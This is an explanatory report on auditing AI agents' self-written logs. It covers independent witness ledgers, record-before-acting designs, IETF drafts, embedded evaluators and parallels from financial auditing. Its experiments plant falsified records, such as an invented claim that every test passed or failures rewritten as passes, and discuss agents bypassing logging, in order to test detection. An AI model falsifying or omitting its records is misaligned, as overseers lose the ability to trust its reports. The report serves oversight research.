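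The approval record has to be complete here because the violation is a missing approval. A policy such as a $500 refund limit is simpler to test, because one authentic entry for a $700 refund shows that the agent broke it, even if every other record has gaps. Under Zhao's assumptions, that entry could come from the agent's own log, so a log the agent writes itself is better evidence that it broke a policy than that it followed one.

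### Why the completeness score cannot help

The refund record's 0.95 has this problem. The entries and the harness's list are the same whether or not the agent paid a second refund that the harness missed, so the harness and any auditor who recomputes the score get 0.95 either way. The same is true of any score f(R, K) that depends only on the recorded entries R and the expected events K.

Rebuilding a sample of runs also misses any run that left no record, because the auditor draws the sample from existing records. If 70 of 100 rebuilds succeed, that 70% success rate applies only to runs that left records.

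An emitter may have information that its entries don't contain, though. If the harness detected that it lost an event, it can lower the score or report the loss. Such a report deserves attention because a company seldom gains by inventing a gap in its own records. A high score means at most that the emitter detected no serious gap, or detected one and didn't report it. So when the same harness scores one run at 0.60 and another at 0.95, the lower score is more believable.

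### Recording a decision before acting on it

Emitters can at least prevent many accidental omissions. Shaw studied Oathpost, software that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain in a database and answers the agent only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk. If it can't write the entry, it returns a "service unavailable" error instead of a decision.

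Other systems answer first and record afterwards, which is faster but leaves a moment when the agent can act on a decision that has no lasting record. Shaw cites the operators of a language model gateway, who reported that their first audit queue of this kind silently lost data in production.

Shaw tested the stricter design by causing 13 types of fault in the parts it depends on, including database crashes, frozen processes, network cuts, slow connections and full storage. Each type had five runs, and five more runs had no fault, for a total of 70. Each run lasted 75 seconds at about 30 requests per second, with most faults lasting from second 20 to second 40. The client gave every request a unique number and kept its own record of the answers. After each run, a separate program compared that record with the chain.

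| What the client received | Requests | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | The chain held every one exactly once, though 4,548 arrived late |
| A refusal to decide | 29,166 | The chain held a decision for 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | The chain held decisions for 287 |
| Total | 155,946 | No decision in the chain lacked a request |

All 70 chains verified. To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw ran a deliberately weakened version five times. The database confirmed each entry before it was safely on disk, and Shaw then crashed it. Every run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, for a total of seven. All five chains still verified because the lost entries were the newest, as in the four-entry example, and only the client's separate record exposed the loss.

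The 155,946 requests make the main result look stronger than it is. Losses are most likely in the fraction of a second around a fault, so Shaw treats each fault as one trial, and most types of fault occurred only five times. Five trials without a loss are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, by the formula used earlier for rebuild tests. The weakened version lost data in all five of its runs, so the comparison would probably have caught a frequent loss after database crashes. This is weaker evidence that it would have caught losses after other faults, and Shaw did not similarly test the checks for duplicates, decisions without a request or broken chains.

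Shaw ran everything on one Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use. The tests crashed processes but never cut the power, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it. Shaw also assumes that the operator is honest and that every call passes through the decision service. In Zhao's terms, recording first can remove the worlds in which a crash erases a decision the agent has acted on, but not those in which the agent bypasses the service or the operator deletes the newest entries.

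### What recording first costs

At low load, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. Over five repetitions, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second (range 19.4 to 63.9) with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Throughput is limited because the software must finish one entry in a chain before it starts the next. Four organisations, each with its own chain and its own copy of the service, together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

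At 58.5 decisions per second, the service could deliver about five million a day, far more than an online shop needs for refunds. A distant database would be a bigger problem. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip between the service and the database, the service delivered only about one decision per second.

The weakened setting reduced safety without clearly increasing speed on this machine. It reached 59.6 decisions per second, which is within the normal variation of the safe setting, because waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds that each entry occupied the chain. An auditor who is told that safe writing is too slow should ask for the measurements behind that claim.

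### Gap markers

When the decision service is unavailable, Oathpost's client either refuses the call or lets it run with a gap marker, depending on which the company has chosen. The default is to let it run. The client saves the marker to its own disk before the call proceeds and sends it to the central log later.

Shaw tested both settings in 20 further runs with 17,810 calls, crashing the database, the decision service or a supporting cache in 15 of them. Under the strict setting, no call ran without a recorded permission. Under the permissive one, every call that ran left a decision, a gap marker or both. Of the 168 markers, 65 belonged to calls that also had a decision in the chain. In those cases the service was slow, so the client timed out after two seconds, wrote a marker and ran the call. The service then recorded its decision. Adding the decisions to the markers therefore counts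 these calls twice. Shaw suggests linking each marker to the decision the client stopped waiting for, but has not tested this.

A log with no gap markers is harder to interpret because every call may have had a decision, or the client may have crashed before it could save a marker. The study did not cover such crashes. Sharif's format similarly requires the agent to insert an error entry when it resumes after a crash, but the agent can do this only if it detects that something is missing. An auditor can use either kind of entry as evidence of a gap, but shouldn't rely on its absence to conclude that the log is complete.

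### Why "recorded" does not mean "executed"

The 4,548 late decisions in the main experiment arrived more than two seconds after the client sent the request. By then, Oathpost's own client software would have timed out. The chain contains a permission for each of these calls, but whether the call ran depends on the client's setting.

| What the record contains | Strict setting | Permissive setting |
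|---|---|---|
| A permission that arrived in time | The call could run | The call could run |
| A permission that arrived late or never | The call did not run | The call ran, and there should also be a gap marker |
| A gap marker and no decision | Should not occur | The call ran without a decision |

If the refund company used the strict setting and an auditor counted permissions as payments, the total would be too high. Even a call that ran doesn't prove payment, since the bank may have rejected the request. Similarly, Abak (2026) notes in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* that a record of sending a "stop" instruction doesn't establish that the agent's controls received or applied it. A missing acknowledgement doesn't establish that they failed to receive it, either.

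Recording decisions still has an advantage over recording actions, because a refused refund leaves no action to log. But a record of a decision can't show by itself that the decision came before the action. As Bradley B. explains, two matching records show that both sides agree about what happened, but not that they agree about the order, and a hash chain orders only the events inside it. A company could pay a refund, add the permission a minute later and still have a valid chain that agrees with the processor's ledger.

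Bradley B. proposes making the action depend on something that didn't exist before the decision. The decision service would generate an unpredictable code with each permission, and the payment processor would refuse any refund without one and store the code with the payment. An auditor could then match the codes to confirm that each decision came before its payment, without relying on any clock. Each code must work only once, or a single permission could cover any number of refunds. It must also expire, or the agent could pay a refund in June on a permission it received in January.

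## Comparing the record with one kept by an outside witness

An auditor who suspects that the refund log is missing a payment needs a second list of payments that the shop's software didn't write, since Zhao's proof rules out settling the question from the log alone. Getting and using that list takes three steps:

1. Find the points that every action of the relevant kind must pass. A refund can't reach a customer without going through the payment processor. An agent that works on a computer has two such points, because it must call a language model to decide what to do, and it must start programs or change files to do it.
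2. Have a party outside the emitter's control record what passes those points.
3. Reconcile the two records in both directions, by looking in the agent's record for every entry the witness has, and in the witness's record for every entry the agent has.

Suppose Monday's refunds look like this.

| Request | Agent's log | Processor's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 5101 | $120, order 8841 | $120, order 8841 |
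| 5102 | $45, order 8850 | $45, order 8850 |
| 5103 | $60, order 8862 | No entry |
| 5104 | No entry | $60, order 8871 |

The log and the ledger each list three refunds totalling $225, so an auditor who compared only counts and totals would find nothing wrong. Checking each ledger entry against the log shows that the log omits 5104, and checking each log entry against the ledger shows that the agent logged 5103, which the processor never paid.

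The auditor should set the matching rules before seeing either list. Request 5103 may have an innocent explanation, such as the processor booking it on Tuesday, so the rules should state how long to wait for a match. They should also allow each ledger entry to match only one log entry. Otherwise, an agent that logged one refund twice would appear to have made two refunds.

### What agent frameworks keep today

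The November 2026 version of *Hearsay* tests this procedure on AI agents that fix software. The researchers first searched sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself, in one case with its own checksum. The other thirteen kept no comparable log.

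A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators checked only verdicts about other properties, so this result depends on the two models. But a critic could refute it just by pointing to such a record in one framework's code.

The team then set up its own witness, which had two parts. A proxy between the harness and the language model logged every request and reply, and a second logger recorded every program the agent started and every file it changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, with timestamps from a public service. The team ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, with 140 runs using Claude Sonnet 5, 140 using DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84 using GPT-5.5.

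To test what a hash chain adds, the researchers gave one to a harness called aider and altered the harness to write false records. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Reconciling the records with the ledger caught all 28 false records and flagged none of 28 honest aider records.

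The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

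A record that leaves out refused calls hides what the model tried to do, but it doesn't hide any change to a file, because those calls never ran. If a refund agent requested $3,000, was refused and then requested $120, the record would show only the second request. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger, 33 would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

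### What readers can tell from the record alone

The researchers tested whether a skilled reader could spot such problems without a witness. They gave three language models and a panel of people the harness's record of each run, the failing test's earlier output and the changes to the code, and asked them to identify the fault that the agent was addressing. A separate test used 115 pairs of records, in which one copy of each pair had a single entry removed, changed or added. The readers had to say whether the copy they saw had been altered.

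| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it had only the final code. But even the best reader overall missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught 85% of them, but it also called two in five clean records altered. Cruder tampering would be easier to spot than these alterations, because the researchers had revised their method until a strong model could not reliably pick the altered copy from a pair shown side by side.

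The models had particular trouble detecting omissions. When the researchers asked directly whether an aider record was a faithful account, Claude answered no for 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek answered no for more of the honest records (11 of 14) than the incomplete ones (8 of 14). Claude did much better with the invented statement about the tests, answering no for all 14 records that contained it. DeepSeek answered no for 11 of those, the same number as for the honest records. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

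The models also overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and say which were corroborated, meaning they rested on something other than the agent's own words. Software then applied the same test by checking who had written each passage. By that test, Claude's figure was 18 percentage points too high, DeepSeek's 46 and Gemini's 55. Even the software's standard was lenient, since it counted tool output that the harness had filed itself. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, and between 4% and 15% did not appear in the material at all. An overseer who has a model review agent logs should therefore not rely on the model's claim to have found independent support.

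When the models were also given the ledger, how often they named the fault changed by two points or less in the main set of runs. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was again the agent's own words, and a ledger can prove that the agent said the tests passed, but not that they did. The researchers used software to check the record against the ledger for alterations and didn't ask the models to do this.

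### What the two-way comparison found

The software splits each record into units, such as one reply or one tool output, and looks for each unit in the other account. Some text legitimately appears only in the record, such as a final tool output that the harness never sends back to the model, so the rules need exemptions. The results depend heavily on when the researchers wrote those exemptions.

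| Records tested | Alterations found | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, with only the exemptions named beforehand | Not reported separately | 37 of 115 |
| DeepSeek runs, with exemptions added after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with every rule fixed before the first run | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Whether anybody could use the method would depend on whether it raised 37 false alarms or one. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 records are false. At the rates in the DeepSeek runs, the checks would find about 95 of them. They would also flag about 3,200 honest records with the original exemptions, or about 86 with the full list. But some of the added exemptions were fitted to the records they were then tested on, so the estimate of 86 could be too low.

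The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions to their repository before any of the records existed. The software raised no false alarms in the 84 unaltered records, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5% by the formula used earlier for rebuild tests. This result covers only entries that appear in the record but not in the ledger. The software also reported ledger entries missing from 15 of the 84 records, but these were real omissions, caused by SWE-agent dropping calls.

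Rules that are too loose would also produce no false alarms. To rule out that explanation, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the software flagged every one.

The first GPT-5.5 test covered three harnesses. When the researchers later applied the same rules to the other two, they found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms. They found five of the 52 only after changing how their script read one harness's database export, so the count under a strict reading of the original plan is 47. The researchers also asked a model that knew all the rules to add false entries that the checks would miss. This exposed one gap, which they closed.

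### What the ledger misses

A ledger of model traffic holds only what passes between the harness and the model. It often lacks the last tool output of a run, because the run ends before the harness sends that output to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. The checks also don't cover the prompts that a harness writes, because the witness has no independent version to compare them with.

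A harness can also falsify text before it reaches either the model or the record, so that the same false text passes through the proxy and into the ledger. The researchers built a harness that changed failed test results into passes in this way. It had a failed result to change in 11 of 14 runs. The witness's program monitor had logged each test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this revealed the alteration in all 11 runs without flagging any of 14 honest ones. An auditor should therefore want a recorder both on the model's traffic, which shows what the harness sent to the model, and in the environment, which shows what the programs did.

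The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, run by one operator. Longer tasks have more entries to match and more chances for the two records to differ for legitimate reasons, so the false alarm rate could be higher.

### How to test a witness's independence

A company may describe a log as independent because a different program writes it, even though the same engineers can edit it. The auditor should find out who can write to the witness's record, preferably by testing. In the early *Hearsay* runs, the harness and the witness shared a database account, and the harness had the login details. None of the five harnesses misused this access, but any of them could have added entries in the witness's name. The researchers later gave each writer its own account, then tried to add a witness entry from the harness's account, and the database rejected it. An auditor can run the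 same test with the refund agent's credentials. Administrator access needs a separate check, because the database's owner could still have switched off its protections.

A witness's independence also depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who can end its contract. The payment processor earns fees from the shop, but it keeps its ledger to settle its own accounts and would lose money if the ledger were wrong. A vendor whose only job is to log the shop's agent has less reason to resist pressure, a problem that financial auditors also face.

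Next, the auditor should look for ways around the witness. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers put each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection succeeded by any other route. When they first isolated aider, it could no longer download a settings file, so it fell back to a much lower limit on reply length, and seven runs ended after a single call. The team set the limit by hand and repeated the runs. For the refund agent, an auditor could ask the processor for every active access key and check whether staff can issue refunds from a web page that the agent's log doesn't cover.

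A third copy helps when the auditor doubts whoever runs the witness. Model providers often store the calls they receive, and the shop can't change those copies. In the main GPT-5.5 test, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. All 426 matched, but the other 158 calls had no outside confirmation. The researchers fetched the copies from the main test within 24 hours, but an auditor who asks months later may find that the provider has deleted them.

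### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Web security had a similar problem with companies that vouch for their own conduct. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. If an authority issued a certificate without the site owner's knowledge, it could let someone impersonate the site, and the owner might never find out. After a series of such failures, Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, a system that makes certificates public.

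The authority sends each new certificate to several logs that anybody can read. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without these promises, so unlogged certificates are of little use. Outsiders can request proof from a log that it contains a given certificate. If the log can't provide it, the signed promise is evidence against the log. Site owners, or monitoring services working for them, watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

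In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for its own domain that it had not requested. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued it. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google then found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec's second review added 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec's first count was far too low, and outsiders could show this because they had a list that Symantec did not control.

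Two parts of the design would also work for agents. The payment processor could refuse any refund that arrives without a log's signed promise, giving the company a strong reason to log every refund. Each manager could also receive a list of the approvals logged in their name and identify any that were invented, which can't be done from the log alone. The log could not be public, though, because refund details, unlike certificates, are private.

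### Self-recording and independent recording in the IETF drafts

Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, address who should write an agent's record. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no official status as standards.

Sharif lets an agent write its own records at the two lowest of five trust levels, and acknowledges that such an agent could omit or alter entries without anyone outside detecting it. From the third level up, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key. It could be a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through or a process running beside the agent. Sharif uses the word "should", so a system with a good reason to omit this component can still follow the draft.

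According to the draft, independent recording gives stronger evidence because the recording component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That may be true if the concern is a misbehaving agent, but if the refund company runs the gateway, the company may want a bad refund to disappear. The log's opening entry can also include a field declaring the recording mode "independent", but that field is self-attested too. Even if the recorder is independent, an auditor who receives only this log has no other record to compare it with.

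*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to the two-way procedure. In its design, the user's system records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions, and each outside service records what it received. A shared identifier links the three records. For the refund agent, the outside service would be the payment processor, which would record the request it received rather than the one the agent reported.

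The draft lists what the design can't handle, including a service that refuses to record what happened and an operator that controls every role. It also identifies a risk of collusion when the same program runs the agent and keeps the record, and proposes either an independent recorder or registration with a public log that issues receipts. An auditor should prefer the independent recorder, because a receipt, like a checkpoint, can't reveal a record that the company never submitted.

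*COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) uses the term "witness" in a different and misleading sense. The software that runs the agent saves a bundle of files about the run, takes a fingerprint of each, and combines the fingerprints into a single value called the "witness root". Anybody with the files can recompute that value to confirm that they have not changed. This is an integrity check with no second party involved, so, like a hash chain, it can't reveal a refund that the software left out. The draft also requires an entry for every tool call that a policy blocks, which would have helped with SWE-agent, but the software that blocks the call also writes the entry.

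| Draft | Who writes the record | What an auditor can compare | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | The agent, or a separate component at higher trust levels | One log | 19 February 2027 |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | User, agent and service each write their own | Up to three linked accounts | 19 November 2026 |
| G | The software that runs the agent | One set of files and its fingerprint | 11 October 2026 |

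Two of the drafts have expired, although authors often renew drafts. A supplier who claims to follow one of the drafts should name the version, and a supplier who claims to have a "witness" should name the organisation that runs it.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.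 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and sets out protocols on matters such as conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. It describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

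| Term | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models, selected tests, and many transcripts of earlier runs; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace |
| Staff | OpenAI reviews and approves them |
| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report first and can request cuts of non-public information |
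| Unreleased models | Transluce can't publish results about them |
| Full report | Goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce states that this is not comparable to the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what he promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's commitment. The terms also vary between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can access.

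These assessors aren't witnesses in the way the payment processor is, because Transluce's staff will read transcripts that OpenAI's own systems wrote. The *Hearsay* results suggest that careful reading often fails to reveal a missing entry. But people inside a company can do things that a reader of exported files can't, such as question engineers or, with permission, test whether an agent can bypass the logging. They can also arrive before the important events are over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss risks from earlier stages, when the company is already using the model internally.

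A review by METR shows what an outside reviewer can learn from private figures. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private figures, calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version was arguably accurate, but it conveyed more confidence than the evidence supported, as the refund record's 0.90 does. Brinsa also complains that redactions gave the public METR's verdict without the evidence behind it.

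Redaction rights therefore limit what an outside reader can check, even if they don't change the assessor's conclusion. Transluce's agreement partly makes up for this by letting Transluce report which access requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its findings. Those statements are worth looking for first, since they serve the same purpose as a gap marker in an agent's log.

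### Privacy and cost

A witness that records an agent's traffic also collects customers' names, messages and payment details. To avoid this, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores fingerprints of them instead. Two parties can still reconcile their records if both compute fingerprints from identical text. But if one writes "120.00" and the other "120", the fingerprints won't match, and an auditor can't tell the difference in formatting from a real difference in the amount.

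Fingerprints also do little to hide short values. There are only 50,000 possible refunds between one cent and $500, so a laptop could compute the fingerprint of each in under a second and find the one that matches. If both parties mix a shared secret key into the calculation, an outsider without the key can't do this.

Services could also use the shared identifier in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design to link one person's activities across several companies. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a separate identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it. Even a public log that holds only fingerprints reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

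The overhead in the *Hearsay* experiment was modest. The ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the witness kept each version. The logging proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The core software was about 230 lines long, plus 15 to 26 lines of matching rules for each record format. The larger burden is probably the time people spend updating those rules when a harness changes its format and investigating every mismatch.

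For the refund agent, the easiest place to start is the payment processor's ledger, which already exists and covers the action most likely to cost the shop money. If the agent can also run programs or send messages that leave no trace with an outside party, recording all its model traffic makes more sense. That recording has to be continuous, because a run can't be recorded after it has ended, but the auditor can save time by reconciling only a random sample of runs, chosen after the company has handed over its records.

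## What financial auditing does with records a company produces

Financial auditors also work mainly from records that the company produced. A shop's sales ledger, payroll and list of unpaid bills come from its own software, and its managers usually have reasons to prefer one figure to another. The profession has detailed rules for using such records, and researchers have measured some of the ways self-assessment and outside checks fail.

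### Two directions of testing

When managers publish accounts, they implicitly make claims about them, which auditors call assertions. The refund record's 0.95 is an assertion in the same sense. The international standard ISA 315 lists the assertions in accounts, and a student guide from the accountancy body ACCA explains each with an example. They include occurrence (every recorded sale happened), completeness (every sale is in the books), accuracy (the amounts are right), and cut-off (each transaction is in the right period).

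Suppose a furniture wholesaler sells 40 chairs for $3,200. The customer sends an order, a carrier delivers the chairs and keeps a signed receipt, and the wholesaler issues invoice 2291 and enters it in the sales ledger. An auditor can follow this trail in either direction.

| | Testing occurrence | Testing completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Start from | The $3,200 entry in the ledger | The carrier's receipt for 40 chairs |
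| Look for | Invoice 2291, the receipt and the customer's order | Invoice 2291 and its ledger entry |
| What a failed match may reveal | A recorded sale that never happened | A real sale missing from the books |

One test can't replace the other. If the wholesaler delivered the chairs but never entered the invoice, an auditor who picks entries from the ledger can't find the missing sale, however large the sample. If the carrier made 1,000 deliveries and the ledger omits 20 of them, a sample of 60 delivery receipts has about a 71% chance of including at least one of the missing sales.

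The completeness test can detect a missing sale only if the sale appears in the list the test starts from. ACCA's version starts with customer orders and follows them through dispatch notes and invoices to the ledger. If the wholesaler's staff hid a sale and also deleted their copy of the order, that test would miss it. They would have more trouble removing a receipt from the carrier's files.

With debts, auditors usually worry that a company will record too few. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard on audit evidence, states that testing the recorded debts is not relevant when the auditor is looking for understatement, but that payments made after the period, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements may be relevant. For example, a bill paid in January for goods received in December can reveal a debt missing from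 December's accounts. Similarly, customers writing in April may mention refunds missing from the agent's March log.

An auditor can choose the direction of a test by asking which error would benefit the party that produced the records. If the refund company would want to hide an unapproved payment, the auditor should start from the payment processor's ledger. If the company might have invented an approval, the auditor should start from the approval in the agent's log and look for it in the managers' own system.

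### Testing a report before relying on it

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shop's managers approved March's refunds. The shop exports a spreadsheet of 1,200 refunds. The auditor samples 60 and finds an approval for every one. If the export left out refunds above $500, the auditor has learned nothing about the refunds that matter most. The Irish standard has nearly the same example, in which a test of whether payments were authorised is less reliable because the list of payments is incomplete.

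Auditors therefore have to test the spreadsheet as well as the refunds in it. The international standard requires them to evaluate whether information from the company is reliable enough for their purpose, including, where necessary, by getting evidence that it is accurate and complete. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 1105* gives auditors two options:

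- Test the accuracy and completeness of the information itself, for example by matching the refund spreadsheet with the processor's ledger in both directions.
- Test the controls over it, for example by finding out who can edit the export program, reading its filters and checking that changes need approval.

The second option is useful when the same program produces a report every month, because one set of tests can support many reports. It can also fail for many reports at once if the auditor misses a way for staff to change the data.

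Under either option, the auditor must also ask whether the information is precise enough. A monthly refund total, even if accurate and complete, wouldn't show which refunds lacked approval.

AS 1105 states that asking a company's staff doesn't by itself provide sufficient evidence for a relevant assertion, and that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. So if an auditor doubts the refund harness, another thousand entries from it won't resolve the doubt, and neither will an engineer's assurance that it logs everything.

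Both standards generally treat evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. The international standard adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence. That rule could mislead an auditor of AI agents, because the refund model's stated reason is in writing but deserves only about as much trust as an employee's spoken answer to a question.

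Companies also pass on information from outsiders, such as a PDF bank statement. Paragraph .10A, which the PCAOB added to AS 1105, requires the auditor to learn where such information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that should prevent this. According to the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The statement also lets auditors skip the separate testing if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that the information was modified in a way that would make it unreliable.

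That exception saves work where the risk is low, but it would be a poor default for self-graded AI records, because the possibility that the company altered something is often the reason for the audit. If the shop downloads the processor's ledger and emails it to the auditor, the auditor should get a second copy directly from the processor.

The international rules may change. The board that writes them, the IAASB, is accepting comments on a revised ISA 500 until 15 December 2026 (*Latest On Our Projects*, 2026) and expects the final version in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

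### How well companies report their own weaknesses

American law provides a large-scale test of self-assessment. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to test the controls and give a separate opinion. Managers can't report that their controls are effective if they know of a serious flaw, called a material weakness.

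According to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies are exempt from the second requirement if they have less than $75 million of shares in public hands, or up to $700 million if their annual revenue is below $100 million. "Emerging growth companies", which have revenue below $1.235 billion and can keep that status for at most five years, are also exempt. All these companies grade their own controls, and no auditor has to confirm the grade.

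For the 2021 financial year, Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* counted adverse conclusions in 23.7% of managers' reports on their own companies' controls but only 5.8% of auditors' reports. This gap doesn't show that self-assessment works better than outside assessment, because the two sets of reports cover different companies. Managers report at every listed company, including small and new ones with few accounting staff, while auditors' reports come mostly from larger companies with better controls. The 23.7% does show that many managers will report bad news about their own systems, but not how many withhold it.

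Undisclosed weaknesses are hard to count because they don't appear in the reports. Researchers can study companies that later had to correct their accounts and check whether anyone had warned of a weakness while the accounts were wrong. Rice (2011) did this and found that only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness during that period. Most of the others, and their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective.

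GAO describes a 2023 study with a similar result for auditors. Among companies that later corrected their accounts, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the error or the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public.

Companies report weak controls much more often once an error is public. GAO reviewed 100 corrections that companies announced in 2022 and 2023, and managers cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. The rise from about a third to 93% isn't an exact measure of concealment, because the samples differ and some managers probably didn't know about the weakness until the error appeared. Either way, in most of these cases the warning came too late to help an overseer.

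Rice's result covers auditors' reports as well as managers', so it doesn't measure how much more often managers stay silent when no auditor is checking. GAO's sample separates exempt companies from the others, and 73% of the exempt companies cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the rest. That suggests exempt companies had worse controls, but the companies made these admissions after the event, and the sample was too small to represent all companies.

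### Whether the outside opinion is worth its cost

The argument for exempting small companies is about money. GAO found that the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies lost their exemption. One biotechnology company expected its fee to rise from $500,000 to $1 million, with another $400,000 in internal costs. A small company that stays exempt can spend that money on research or staff, and its accounts may be simple enough that an auditor would find little.

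Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to estimate the exemption's savings and costs in dollars. To estimate the savings, they compared the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies, using data from 2003 to 2014, according to a summary by freewritings.law (2018). They then estimated the cost of misreporting, which here means failing to disclose ineffective controls.

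| Effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audit fees that exempt companies saved | $388 million |
| Weaker operating performance at companies that didn't fix their controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that non-disclosure delayed | $935 million |

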